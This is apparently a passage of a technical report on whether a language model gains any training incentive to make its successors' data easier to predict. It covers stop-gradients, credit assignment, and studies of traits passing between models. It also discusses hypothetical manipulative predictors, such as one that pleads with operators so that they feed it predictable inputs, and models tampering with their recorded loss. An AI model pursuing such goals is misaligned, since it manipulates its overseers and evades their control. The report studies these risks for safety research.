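# Why scraped model outputs give the authoring model no gradient, and what would break that

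## How one model's text becomes another model's training data

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, much of it from the public web. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing share of the text on the web has come from language models, so a model trained today learns partly from the output of earlier models. In this report, the earlier model is the *author model* and the later one is the *successor*.

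A successor model gets better scores on text that is easy to predict. If training rewarded the author model for those scores, the author model could learn to write text that its successor can predict more easily, even if that made the text less useful to readers. The standard reply is that ordinary training contains no such reward, because the successor's errors change only the successor. That reply is mostly right, but it has exceptions, and identifying them takes some knowledge of how training works.

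### What training changes

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The *loss* for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a worse prediction has a higher loss. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all the tokens.

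It does so by changing the model's *weights*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, in which a weight is the strength of one connection and training adjusts those strengths when the model makes mistakes. The *gradient* of the loss tells the training algorithm which way to adjust them. It lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. A *gradient step* then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

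θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L(θ) is its gradient, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this step on one batch of text after another, treating the text as fixed and changing only θ.

Deciding what to change in response to a result is the problem of *credit assignment*. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, compares it to working out which moves contributed most to winning or losing a game of chess. In a neural network, the problem is deciding which weights to change, and standard deep learning does this with backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the network. To extend the analogy, a player who studied a bad opening manual may lose because of it. Reviewing the game will change the player's habits, but it won't teach the manual's author anything.

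### From one model to the next

The path from author model to successor has six steps.

1. A developer trains the author model on the text available at the time and arrives at weights θ₁.
2. The developer freezes θ₁ and deploys the model. Answering users runs the network forward and leaves θ₁ as it was.
3. Users send prompts, and the model produces text x by sampling from the probabilities that θ₁ assigns.
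4. Some users publish x, as product pages, articles or forum answers.
5. A crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds, collects x along with everything else. Someone filters the haul into a corpus D.
6. A developer (the same one or a competitor) trains the successor on D. Gradient steps lower the successor's loss, L₂, and end at weights θ₂.

In this notation, retraining the deployed model produces a new model with new weights. θ₁ also covers all the training done before deployment, which usually involves more than predicting web text. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) reviews the published documentation of large models and finds that most go through three stages. Developers pretrain a model on a huge corpus, often scraped from the web. They then fine-tune it, typically with proprietary data and methods, to instil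 particular behaviours. Later they update it, reusing old data and adding newly scraped pages.

Little time can separate these steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went on the European market on July 23, 2026, and according to the company's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), its crawler gathered pages for the model from March 2024 until that same month. The public was using ChatGPT and earlier Claude models throughout that period, so the crawler almost certainly collected text they had generated, although the summary gives no figure for how much of it survived filtering. The summary separately lists synthetic data, which Anthropic or its suppliers deliberately produced with AI models, and conversations that users agreed to share. The developer knows that this data came from a model or from a conversation with one, but scraped text has no such label because strangers posted it.

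Anthropic also drew on Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web that publishes a new crawl roughly every month. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages, 479 million of them at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Most language models are trained partly on this archive, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), but developers generally filter out duplicates and content they consider undesirable. A page that appears in a crawl therefore may not end up in D.

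Researchers had written down a formal version of this loop before model-written text was common on the web. In Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, the running example is a program that tags photographs. Some users let the program tag their pictures and others tag by hand, everyone posts the results, and the developer scrapes the web again to train the next version. If each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, the dataset grows as

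Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ ∪ {m human examples} ∪ {k examples labelled by model fₜ₋₁}

and the next model, fₜ, comes from training on Sₜ. Each model affects the next one through the k examples it labelled. Vu and colleagues extend the picture to several developers. In their version the new public text at each round is an even mixture of output from every developer's latest model, which is closer to how the web works. The author of x and the model that learns from x need not come from the same company.

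The two 2025–2026 treatments of the loop differ on which weights each round of training starts from. Vu and colleagues assume that an update generally starts from the previous version's weights. In the main supervised experiments of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), every round restarted from the same initial model, so only the text passed from one round to the next. In the simplest case, the successor starts from fresh random weights, and x is the only connection between θ₁ and θ₂. A successor that starts from θ₁ is also connected to it through those starting weights, and much of the standard reply has to be reworked for that case.

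### How much of the web models have written

Model-written text makes up enough of D to matter. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that AI had generated or edited text on about 24 percent of all pages in the latest snapshot, and on 32.8 percent of English-language pages. The overall share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. Detectors of AI text make mistakes in both directions, so the team estimated the rate of false alarms from crawls made before 2022, when almost any flagged page had to be a false alarm, and the rate of misses from collections of text of known origin.

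The share is higher among new pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English-language pages from the Internet Archive by the date of their first capture. A detector classified roughly 35 percent of websites newly published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from about zero before ChatGPT. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), written for the Pew Research Center, found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of English pages collected in July 2026, but in over a third of those published after ChatGPT's release. The overall share is lower because it includes older pages that are still online.

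The estimates for the English-language web differ widely, at 10 percent from Pew and 32.8 percent from Visokay and colleagues, although they were made a month apart from the same archive and with the same main detector. Correcting for missed pages explains only a little of the gap. Visokay and colleagues found that the detector missed a little over a quarter of English text written entirely by AI, which would raise Pew's figure only to 13 or 14 percent. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how sensitively each team set the detector. It flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022 for Visokay and colleagues, but about 1 percent or less of Pew's samples from 2021. A stricter setting raises fewer false alarms but also misses more lightly edited text. The exact level is uncertain, but all three studies find steep growth, and the two that examine recent pages separately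 put the share there at about a third.

These percentages don't translate directly into shares of a training corpus, because they are shares of pages and a corpus is measured in tokens. Model-written text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues estimate 29.5 percent for .com pages against 5.8 percent for .gov, and 27.5 percent on the least-linked sites against 11.6 percent on the most-linked. A developer who filters for well-connected or institutional sites would probably collect less of it. The percentages also combine the output of every language model in use, so any one author model accounts for only part of them, though a dominant chatbot's part could still be large.

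### An incentive, and whether training reveals it

A predictor's score can improve because it predicts better or because its target becomes easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces the problem with a content recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning its users' tastes or by driving away the users whose tastes are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike call a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. In cases like this one, they regard it as a form of cheating, since the algorithm has changed the task instead of solving it.

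The same thing could happen across successive language models. Suppose x makes up a tenth of the tokens in D, and the successor's average loss on those tokens is 2.0. If the author model had written more formulaic text, with an average loss of 1.0, L₂ would be 0.1 lower, but the successor would be no better at predicting human-written text.

Krueger and colleagues define terms for the separate question of whether anything would push an author model in that direction. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour at a rate above chance; otherwise it is *hidden* from that learner. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

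A toy problem from the same paper shows how an incentive can exist but be hidden from a learner. The learner must guess two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other in the next round, so the learner has an incentive to guess high to make later rounds easier. A learner that corrects each guess using only the current round's error gets no signal from that later benefit. In the experiments, ordinary gradient descent behaved as intended and did not learn to guess high. Whether the incentive stays hidden depends on the learning procedure, and a second procedure that runs on top of the first and compares results over longer stretches may be able to detect it.

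The incentive to write predictable text is present for language models in the sense of the arithmetic above, but only under a score that includes later models, such as the average loss over a *lineage*, a chain of models in which each one's outputs enter the training data of the next. Predictable text lowers L₂, not the author model's own training loss, which was settled before x existed. It is disputed whether the incentive is revealed to the author model, that is, whether the process that produces θ₁ would favour predictable writing *because* such writing lowers L₂. Ordinary training would not, since no step computes how L₂ depends on θ₁.

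A model's text cannot show whether training rewarded the model for making its successor's data easy to predict. Dolezal and colleagues measured how closely web pages resembled one another in meaning, and AI-generated or AI-assisted pages scored 33 percent higher than the rest. That similarity is roughly what one would expect if training had rewarded predictability, but also if the model stayed close to the average of its own training data, which is the explanation Dolezal and colleagues offer. Krueger and colleagues warn that hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. A successor can also pick up its author's habits from the text without the author having received any credit for them. The evidence has to come from checking whether any path in the training procedure leads from L₂ back to θ₁.

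## Why the successor's loss never reaches the author's weights

The author model's weights do affect the successor's loss. If θ₁ had been different, the author model would have written different text, the crawler would have collected that text, and training would have ended at a different θ₂ with a different L₂. So L₂ has a derivative with respect to θ₁, and it is generally nonzero. The standard reply relies on the narrower fact that ordinary training never computes or applies this derivative.

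### The cross-generation gradient

The corpus D affects L₂ in two ways. It supplies the text on which the developer measures the loss, and it determines, through training, the weights that do the predicting:

L₂ = L(θ₂(D), D), where D contains text x sampled from θ₁

Because x is random, the quantity to differentiate is an average over everything the author model might have written. Let P(x; θ₁) be the probability that the author model answers its users' prompts with one particular set of texts x. Let F(x) be the loss the successor ends up with, on average, if the author model writes x. F covers everything downstream, including the users who decide what to post, the crawler, the filter and the successor's whole training run. The expected loss of the successor is then

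J(θ₁) = Σₓ P(x; θ₁) F(x)

and its gradient is

∇J(θ₁) = Σₓ F(x) ∇P(x; θ₁)

This is the *cross-generation gradient*, and it exists under mild conditions. The author model's probabilities vary smoothly with its weights, there are finitely many texts up to any given length, and F(x) is a number attached to each text. F doesn't have to be smooth, so the sum still has a derivative even if a crawler drops pages for arbitrary reasons. The gradient is zero only if no small change in the author model's weights would change the successor's expected loss to first order, which would be a coincidence.

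### A worked example

Suppose the next corpus consists of short documents, 60 percent of them by people and 40 percent by the author model. People use a certain stock phrase in a third of their documents, and the author model uses it with probability p. The phrase then turns up in the corpus at the rate

q = 0.6 × ⅓ + 0.4p = 0.2 + 0.4p

The successor here is a single number r, its estimate of the probability that a document contains the phrase. Its squared-error loss is (1 − r)² on a document with the phrase and r² on a document without it, so on average

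L₂ = q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²

Training brings r to q, where this average is lowest, and the loss that remains is q(1 − q). No successor can do better, because what is left is the unpredictability of the phrase itself. But p changes how unpredictable the phrase is, with a slope of 0.4(1 − 2q):

| Author model's p | Rate q in the corpus | Successor's loss | Slope of the loss in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
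| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.24 | −0.08 |

At p = 0.5, using the phrase less often would lower the successor's loss, and dropping it would cut the loss by a third. Above 0.75, using it slightly more often would lower the loss, because a phrase that appears nearly everywhere is also easy to predict. The logarithmic loss that language models use gives different numbers, but the slopes have the same sign.

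Suppose p = 0.5 came from the author model's training corpus, where half the documents contained the phrase. The model's loss was then (p − 0.5)² + 0.25, and training stopped at p = 0.5 because the slope there is zero. The slope of 0.08 is real, but the author model receives no update from it because L₂ does not appear in that loss.

The 0.08 comes entirely from the text getting easier to predict. With r held at 0.4, the slope of L₂ in q is 1 − 2r = 0.2, and multiplying by the author model's 40 percent share gives 0.08. A change in the text also changes r, but that contributes nothing because r already minimizes the loss. The incentive to write predictably comes from scoring the successor on text that the author model helped to write. If the developer scored the successor only on documents by people, the best r would be one third, which is how often people use the phrase, and credit passed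 back to the author model would push p towards one third as well.

### Where ordinary training drops the derivative

When a developer trains the successor, each gradient step is

θ₂ ← θ₂ − η ∇L₂

with the gradient taken over θ₂ alone. The optimiser is a program that receives a list of numbers to adjust, and θ₁ is not on the list. It sits in a different file, quite possibly at a different company. This would be enough on its own to keep L₂ from changing the author model, but adding θ₁ to the list would not help, because the software would report a gradient of zero for it.

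This is because the text arrives as stored data. Software for computing gradients records every arithmetic operation that led to the loss, then works backwards through the record. For the successor, the record starts when the program reads tokens from disk. It doesn't include the operations that produced those tokens, which ran on other machines, perhaps years earlier, so the calculation treats D as a constant.

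The effect is the same as putting a *stop-gradient* on D, that is, treating it as fixed when differentiating although it depends on θ₁. In a 2023 post about forecasting systems, Treutlein and Hudson describe the stop-gradient as an operator that returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. No mathematical function does both, so it is a convention, which programming libraries provide under names such as "detach". Their forecaster announces a probability p for some event, and the announcement changes the event's actual probability to f(p). There are then two gradients that are easy to confuse:

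E[∇ℓ] and ∇E[ℓ]

where E stands for the average over outcomes and ℓ is the loss on one outcome. The first takes outcomes that have already happened and asks how the prediction should have differed. The second also counts how a different prediction would have changed which outcomes happen. Treutlein and Hudson show that the first kind of training can settle only on forecasts that come true at the announced rate, whereas the second favours whatever forecast scores best once its own influence is included. Training on a stored corpus uses the first kind. The cross-generation gradient is of the second kind, and it concerns weights that aren't even in the calculation.

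Even if a developer removed both obstacles by keeping θ₁ in memory and running the author model, the corpus and the successor as one program, the derivative would still stop at the sampled tokens. Nudging a weight might raise a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.51, but the sampled token either stays the same or changes to a different one, with no values in between to differentiate. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) points out that backpropagation is enough only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the parameters. In the paper's terms, a parameter *influences* a cost if any chain of dependence connects them, and *deterministically influences* it if no random draw interrupts the chain. θ₁ influences L₂, but not deterministically, because the author model's tokens are drawn at random.

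### What credit through sampled text would take

There is a standard way to get a gradient past a random draw. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇P = P ∇log P, and putting this into the formula for the cross-generation gradient turns it into

∇J(θ₁) = Σₓ P(x; θ₁) F(x) ∇log P(x; θ₁) = E[F(x) ∇log P(x; θ₁)]

The sum over all possible texts is now an average over the texts that the author model samples, so samples are enough to estimate it. ∇log P(x; θ₁) is the change in the weights that makes x more likely. If the reward is minus the loss, the update makes each sampled text more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. In reinforcement learning, this estimator is called the *policy gradient*. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists it under the names score function, likelihood ratio and REINFORCE.

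According to the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), the identity requires only that samples be easy to draw and that the gradient of their log-probability be available in closed form. The downstream process F can be a black box, which matters here because no one will differentiate through the decisions of forum users and a competitor's filtering rules.

In the phrase example the identity recovers the right answer. At p = 0.5 the derivative of the log-probability is 1/p = 2 for a document with the phrase and −1/(1 − p) = −2 for one without. The successor, predicting r = 0.4, has a loss of 0.36 on the former and 0.16 on the latter. Averaging over the author model's documents gives

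0.5 × 2 × 0.36 + 0.5 × (−2) × 0.16 = 0.20

and the author model's 40 percent share of the corpus brings this to 0.08, the slope in the table. One step with η = 1 would move p from 0.50 to 0.42 and lower the successor's loss from 0.24 to about 0.233. Repeating the step would take p to zero.

That calculation used a separate loss for each document. The survey notes that ∇log P averages to zero, so a reward common to all texts produces no update on average, and credit comes only from differences in reward. If the developer knew only the successor's overall loss, every document would get the same reward, and rewards would differ only between successors. The estimate would still be right on average, but with a million documents in the corpus, 400,000 of them by the author model, an estimate from a single training run would have a standard deviation of about 300, against a true value of 0.08. Schulman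 and colleagues recommend subtracting a *baseline*, usually the expected loss, which removes most of this noise. But to know the expected loss, the developer would have to train other successors or find some substitute.

Other estimators don't avoid the problem. For continuous quantities, one can usually differentiate through the sample itself, but He and Wu (2026) prove in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* that for common discrete variables no such estimator is exact for every differentiable downstream function. Their own method is exact for polynomials up to a chosen degree. The older straight-through estimator keeps the sampled value but substitutes an artificial derivative in the backward pass, which introduces bias. Both methods need the derivative of F, which would require a differentiable route through the web. Other methods instead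 evaluate F at extra points, but here each evaluation means training another successor.

Assigning credit for scraped text would require someone to combine the author model's probabilities with a reward matched to each text, but different parties usually hold these. The successor's developer computes a loss for every document during training, but a scraped page doesn't come with the name of the model that wrote it or the prompt that model was answering, and the probability of x depends on both. The author model's developer has θ₁ and perhaps logs of the prompts, but doesn't see a competitor's losses. Users' edits count as part of F, so they needn't prevent credit assignment, provided someone can still match the edited page to the original sample. A company that builds both models could in principle have both the probabilities and the matched rewards, but ordinary pretraining doesn't combine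 them.

The order of events is the remaining obstacle. The developer freezes θ₁ before the author model writes x, and L₂ doesn't exist until long after that. By the time anyone could estimate the cross-generation gradient, x is already on the web. A developer could then unfreeze θ₁ and take the gradient step, but the change would appear only in text written by the resulting new model.

Repairing one of these gaps leaves the others in place. If a developer keeps training θ₁ by ordinary next-token prediction after L₂ is known, θ₁ still gets no gradient from L₂, because the new text is again a constant. (This leaves aside the connection through shared starting weights.) Passing credit for L₂ back to θ₁ takes a deliberate procedure, and researchers have built some that compute the missing derivative.

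### Later tokens do reach earlier computation

Within a training text, by contrast, the loss on a later token does send a gradient back to earlier computation. In a *transformer*, the usual architecture for language models, the network runs once at every position in the text and produces intermediate results called *hidden states*. A mechanism called *attention* lets the computation at later positions use them. A model therefore gets credit for preparing for later tokens, even though the loss at each position concerns only the next one.

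Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, wrote this gradient out. If θᵢ stands for the weights as used at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, then

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θᵢ} ℓⱼ

The terms with j > i reward computation at position i for its usefulness later. Wu and colleagues tested how much these terms matter by training models without them. They first used an artificial task in which each position receives a random number whose sine is useless at that position but often needed at the next ten. Ordinary training reached normalised losses between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the sines were needed. Without the j > i terms, the losses were between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the loss of a model that always answers zero. So transformers learn to prepare for later positions when a task requires it.

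Ordinary English required it much less. A 124-million-parameter model of the GPT-2 design reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 without the later terms. A model that could not read earlier positions scored 5.33, so later positions mostly used information that earlier ones had computed for their own predictions. In tests on models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, removing the terms raised the loss more in larger models. janus (2023) had reported the same trend from informal experiments, without figures, in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post whose text GPT-4 mostly wrote under janus's direction.

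Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*. They split the gradient at each position into a part from that position's own prediction and a part from all later predictions, and suspected that the two compete for the same hidden states. They then built a transformer with separate streams for predicting the next token and for supporting later predictions. Its validation loss was lower than a standard transformer's at all five sizes they trained, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and 0.068 at 1.7 billion. Variants with the same extra computation but no separation improved less, which suggests that the gradient from later predictions is strong enough to interfere with the gradient from the position's own prediction.

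Models also represent words they have not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that the more capable Qwen-3 models they studied internally represent a coming word such as "accountant", and that this representation causes them to write "an" instead of "a". On rhyming couplets, the models often represented a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) detected information about upcoming words at the line break before a rhyming line. The information was clearer in larger models, though its strength varied widely between three model families. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that how far ahead the information reaches depends on the task.

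During pretraining, the model's input is always the token in the corpus, never its own guess at the previous position. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for choosing "an" to make the next token easier to predict. A person had already written "an accountant" in the training text, and the model scored well on "an" because it anticipated the noun. Had the person written "a plumber", predicting "an" would have raised the loss, however easy "accountant" might have been afterwards.

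Caspar Oesterheld gave an example in the comments on janus's post. One component of a model must output the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and a second, weaker component must output the eleventh, 89. The first component could make the second's task easier by encoding the ninth number in the decimals, as in 55.0000000000034, so that the second only has to add 55 and 34. Training never teaches the first component to do this, because the second component receives the true 55 from the training data instead of the first component's output, and the extra digits make the first component less accurate. Even if the second component received the extra digits, the update to the first component's weights would not depend on the second component's loss.

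No attention connects an author model to its successor, and no hidden states pass between them. The successor receives only tokens from the author, and even within a single sequence, the pretraining gradient assigns no credit for the choice of tokens.

janus's term for this property is *consequence-blindness*: the training data already exist and don't depend on what the model predicts. The post adds that the assumption partly breaks down when models train on text from other models. For separate sets of weights that seems too strong. The successor's predictions can't alter a corpus that somebody has already collected, and the author model isn't in training. What does change is that D may now resemble the successor's own behaviour, because similar models write similar text. Such a correlation can matter in other ways, but it does not supply the derivative of L₂ with respect to θ₁.

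Reinforcement learning is an exception to consequence-blindness. A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* pointed to OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason in text before answering. Each token it writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, and a policy gradient can credit the earlier sampled tokens with the reward for the outcome. This credit reaches back to the start of the *episode*, which is one complete attempt at a task with its reward. That reward does not include the loss of a model trained a year later on the published transcript.

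### The argument in 2019

The argument took shape in 2019, in online discussions about a single predictor that can influence its own future data. *Predictors as Agents* (interstice, 2019), a pseudonymous forum post, began by arguing the opposite. If a predictor's outputs affect the world, several predictions may each come true once made, and interstice expected training to favour whichever was easiest to get right.

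A later note at the top of the post withdrew the claim. Suppose a model can make either of two self-fulfilling predictions, and it predicts A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. A then happens 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, so the data match the model's split and training has nothing to correct there. Training improves the model's detailed picture of each outcome, but it doesn't shift weight from A to B, even if B is easier to predict. But the comments on the post had already pointed out that a method that tried many parameter settings and kept the best performer would move towards B.

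In *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions*, Byrnes (2019) wrote that a language model's inputs are ordinarily documents downloaded earlier, in an order fixed in advance, whatever the model guesses. Byrnes was worried about systems whose outputs do affect their later inputs. For instance, a model might print a plea for help from inside a graphics processor because it had worked out that the operators would respond by feeding it only zeros, which are easy to predict. In reply, interstice argued that gradient descent would discourage this, because the plea is a bad prediction of the next words. The immediate update would make the plea less likely, and no later update would credit it for the zeros.

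Byrnes was not fully persuaded, for a good reason. A capable predictor looks for wider patterns that help it guess the next word, and it may infer that saying X will cause Y. If it rates Y as unlikely, it should raise its estimate of Y. A system that gets the direction of causation wrong might instead lower its estimate of X, and so select its output partly for the consequences. Nothing would have rewarded this behaviour; it would be a side effect of reasoning that is useful elsewhere.

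*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) gives the most general statement of the argument. A network answers a series of questions, and its answer to one can change a later one. Accepting a small loss now for a large gain later would reduce the total loss. But the gain reinforces the computation that produced the good later answer, while the computation that made that question easy gets only the small loss. Demski describes the loss as depending on the weights through a "legitimate" channel, the quality of each prediction, and an "illegitimate" one, the influence of one answer on other examples. Training optimises through the first and puts a stop-gradient on the second. Reinforcement learning differs because it tracks how actions help over time.

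In a lineage, the two channels belong to different models. θ₂ affects L₂ through the quality of its predictions, and θ₁ affects it through the data. The 2019 argument therefore applies more strongly here than to the single network it was made for. In a single network, the weights that shape the data also benefit later, so Demski needed a further argument, about parts of the network that free-ride on the manipulation, to show that this overlap would not sustain the manipulation. A lineage doesn't have this overlap because the author and successor have separate weights.

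Rohin Shah, commenting on *Partial Agency*, attributed the effect to learning algorithms' assumption that their data points are independent. Supervised learning treats each example, a question with its answer, as an independent draw from a fixed source. An algorithm that assumes this cannot represent its answer to one example changing the next, so its gradients give no incentive to exploit that influence. Shah applied the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, with whole episodes in place of single examples, which is why credit there stops at the end of an episode. Demski replied that independence is the clearest illustration but isn't essential, since some prediction methods that don't assume it also give no credit for manipulation. Shah agreed that independence does not explain every case.

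In the same discussion, Wei Dai raised the different concern that gradient descent might produce a model that searches for ways to make the recorded loss small by any available means, including tampering with the computer that stores it. Another commenter thought this unlikely because such a goal requires an elaborate model of the machine, and expected models by default to develop simple goals that are easy to specify in terms of their inputs. The reply was that models with those simpler goals would do less well on diverse enough training data, so further training might eventually produce the other kind. The derivation above covers only what training rewards, and a trained model's goals can go beyond that. If an author model acquired a goal concerning its successors for some unrelated reason, a zero update from L₂ would neither strengthen nor remove it.

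## How traits spread down a lineage without any credit to the author

Later language models often share habits with earlier ones, such as a favourite word, a tone or an opinion. A successor can acquire these habits simply by imitating its training text, so they can persist even if nothing rewards them.

*Copying* happens whenever a successor trains on an author model's text, which changes the successor's weights to match that text. Experiments show that copying can carry a trait through many generations without *credit*, which is a change to the author model's weights because of something that happened after it wrote.

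### Copying without credit

In the earlier phrase example, the successor picked up part of the author model's habit even though the habit raised its loss. Credit would instead have made the author model use the phrase less.

Imitation can pass on any regularity in the text, useful or not. Riis (2026) proves a general version of this in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*. A model that minimises its average loss on a public collection of texts recovers that collection's next-token probabilities, or the closest match its architecture can represent.

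Riis also analyzes what happens when model output replaces part of the corpus at every round and nobody filters it. In the simplest case, where models learn only how common each word is, a word's expected share of the next corpus equals its share of the current one. A common habit can therefore last a long time without a reward, though rare words tend to vanish by chance, a well-known and separate effect of repeated self-training.

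We can tell copying from credit by comparing the author model with what it would have been if nobody had trained the successor. If the successor only copied, the author model's weights and text would be the same in both cases. Credit would have updated the author model's weights in a way that depended on the successor's loss, so its later text would differ.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a habit that spread from one model to the next. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models behind ChatGPT increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. These numbers did not look alarming at the time, but they rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then noticed that the creatures were concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality.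 That setting accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else.

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach its models the Nerdy personality, rewarding a playful, nerdy style. To find the cause, it compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. Reinforcement learning changes weights that the model uses everywhere, so a habit can spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded.

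The habit also got into training data. Developers reuse some of the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

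OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids the model to talk about these creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query.

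The model did get credit in this case, but only for how nerdy its own answers sounded. The reward was used to update the model that had just written the answer, and it did not depend on how well any later model would predict that answer. GPT-5.4 would have had the same goblin habit if OpenAI had never built GPT-5.5. The habit started because of the reward, and it could have reached a later model through imitation alone.

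It is less clear how much of the spread went through text. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the faulty reward, so that reward may have affected GPT-5.5 directly. OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a model trained without the reused answers. This loop was also more direct than the one through the web, because OpenAI chose the data itself.

### An owl preference carried by numbers

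Controlled experiments can exclude a hidden reward. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built lineages in which they set up every step. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 90 question-and-answer pairs in which every answer named the owl. This first author model then continued 30,000 short sequences of random numbers. A filter kept only the continuations made up entirely of digits and punctuation, and a fresh copy of the original Qwen model trained on those. That successor wrote numbers for another fresh copy, and so on for ten generations. Only the first author model trained on text about owls.

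Vo and colleagues asked every generation to choose an animal in 20 new questions and collected three answers to each question. The first author model named owls in 100 percent of its answers. Across three lineages, the first successors named owls in 55.6 percent of answers and the tenth successors in 21.1 percent. The original Qwen model never named owls in 300 answers.

Earlier work had found this effect, known as *subliminal learning*, over a single training step, but only when the two models started from the same weights or behaved very similarly. Vo and colleagues cite a result from that work that helps explain why. If the successor and the author model share a starting point, a small enough step towards imitating the author model on any data cannot move the successor further from it, as measured by the loss that trained the author model. Learning to write the author model's numbers can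 therefore also move the successor's preferences towards the author model's.

No step in this pipeline updated an author model after it had written its numbers, yet the preference lasted ten generations. It weakened over that time, as one would expect from imperfect copying. Owl answers fell by almost half at the first step, and by about a tenth of what remained at each later step.

The models kept more of the trait internally than their answers showed. Vo and colleagues measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted from the original model's, in the direction typical of owl-trained models. By the tenth generation, the shift was 57.5 percent of the first author model's. When the researchers removed the standard instructions that precede every conversation with Qwen, the tenth generation stopped naming owls altogether, but the internal shift remained on all 20 questions. Someone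 who tested only the answers could wrongly conclude that a trait had died out.

The filter strongly affected whether the trait passed on at all. Eight first-generation author models, trained identically except for the random seed, named owls in every test answer. But the share of their number answers that survived the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent, because some kept writing words when asked for numbers. The model with the lowest share left only 444 usable examples. When Vo and colleagues cut a successful lineage's data to the same size, its successor's owl rate fell from 36.7 to 3.9 percent. The original model scored 2.5 percent on the same questions, so almost none of the trait remained.

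In two variants with more trainable weights, the first author models mentioned owls in 83 and 72 percent of a sample of their number answers. The filter discarded most of that output, and the successors named owls in only 1.7 and 0 percent of their answers, probably in part because so little data remained. The trait hardly spread, even though nothing had penalised the author models for showing it.

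These results come from a narrow setting. The researchers chose two of the three lineages because the filter kept so much of their output, so 21.1 percent is not an estimate for a typical lineage. Ten generations are too few to show whether the rate reaches zero. Every generation also started from the same original weights. A competitor's model that starts from random weights would be much less likely to pick up a preference for owls from numbers, though it could still learn to mention goblins from text that mentions them. Vo and colleagues cite work in which ordinary language carried a hidden trait between different architectures, so shared starting weights may matter less for prose.

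### Repeated fine-tuning on seven traits

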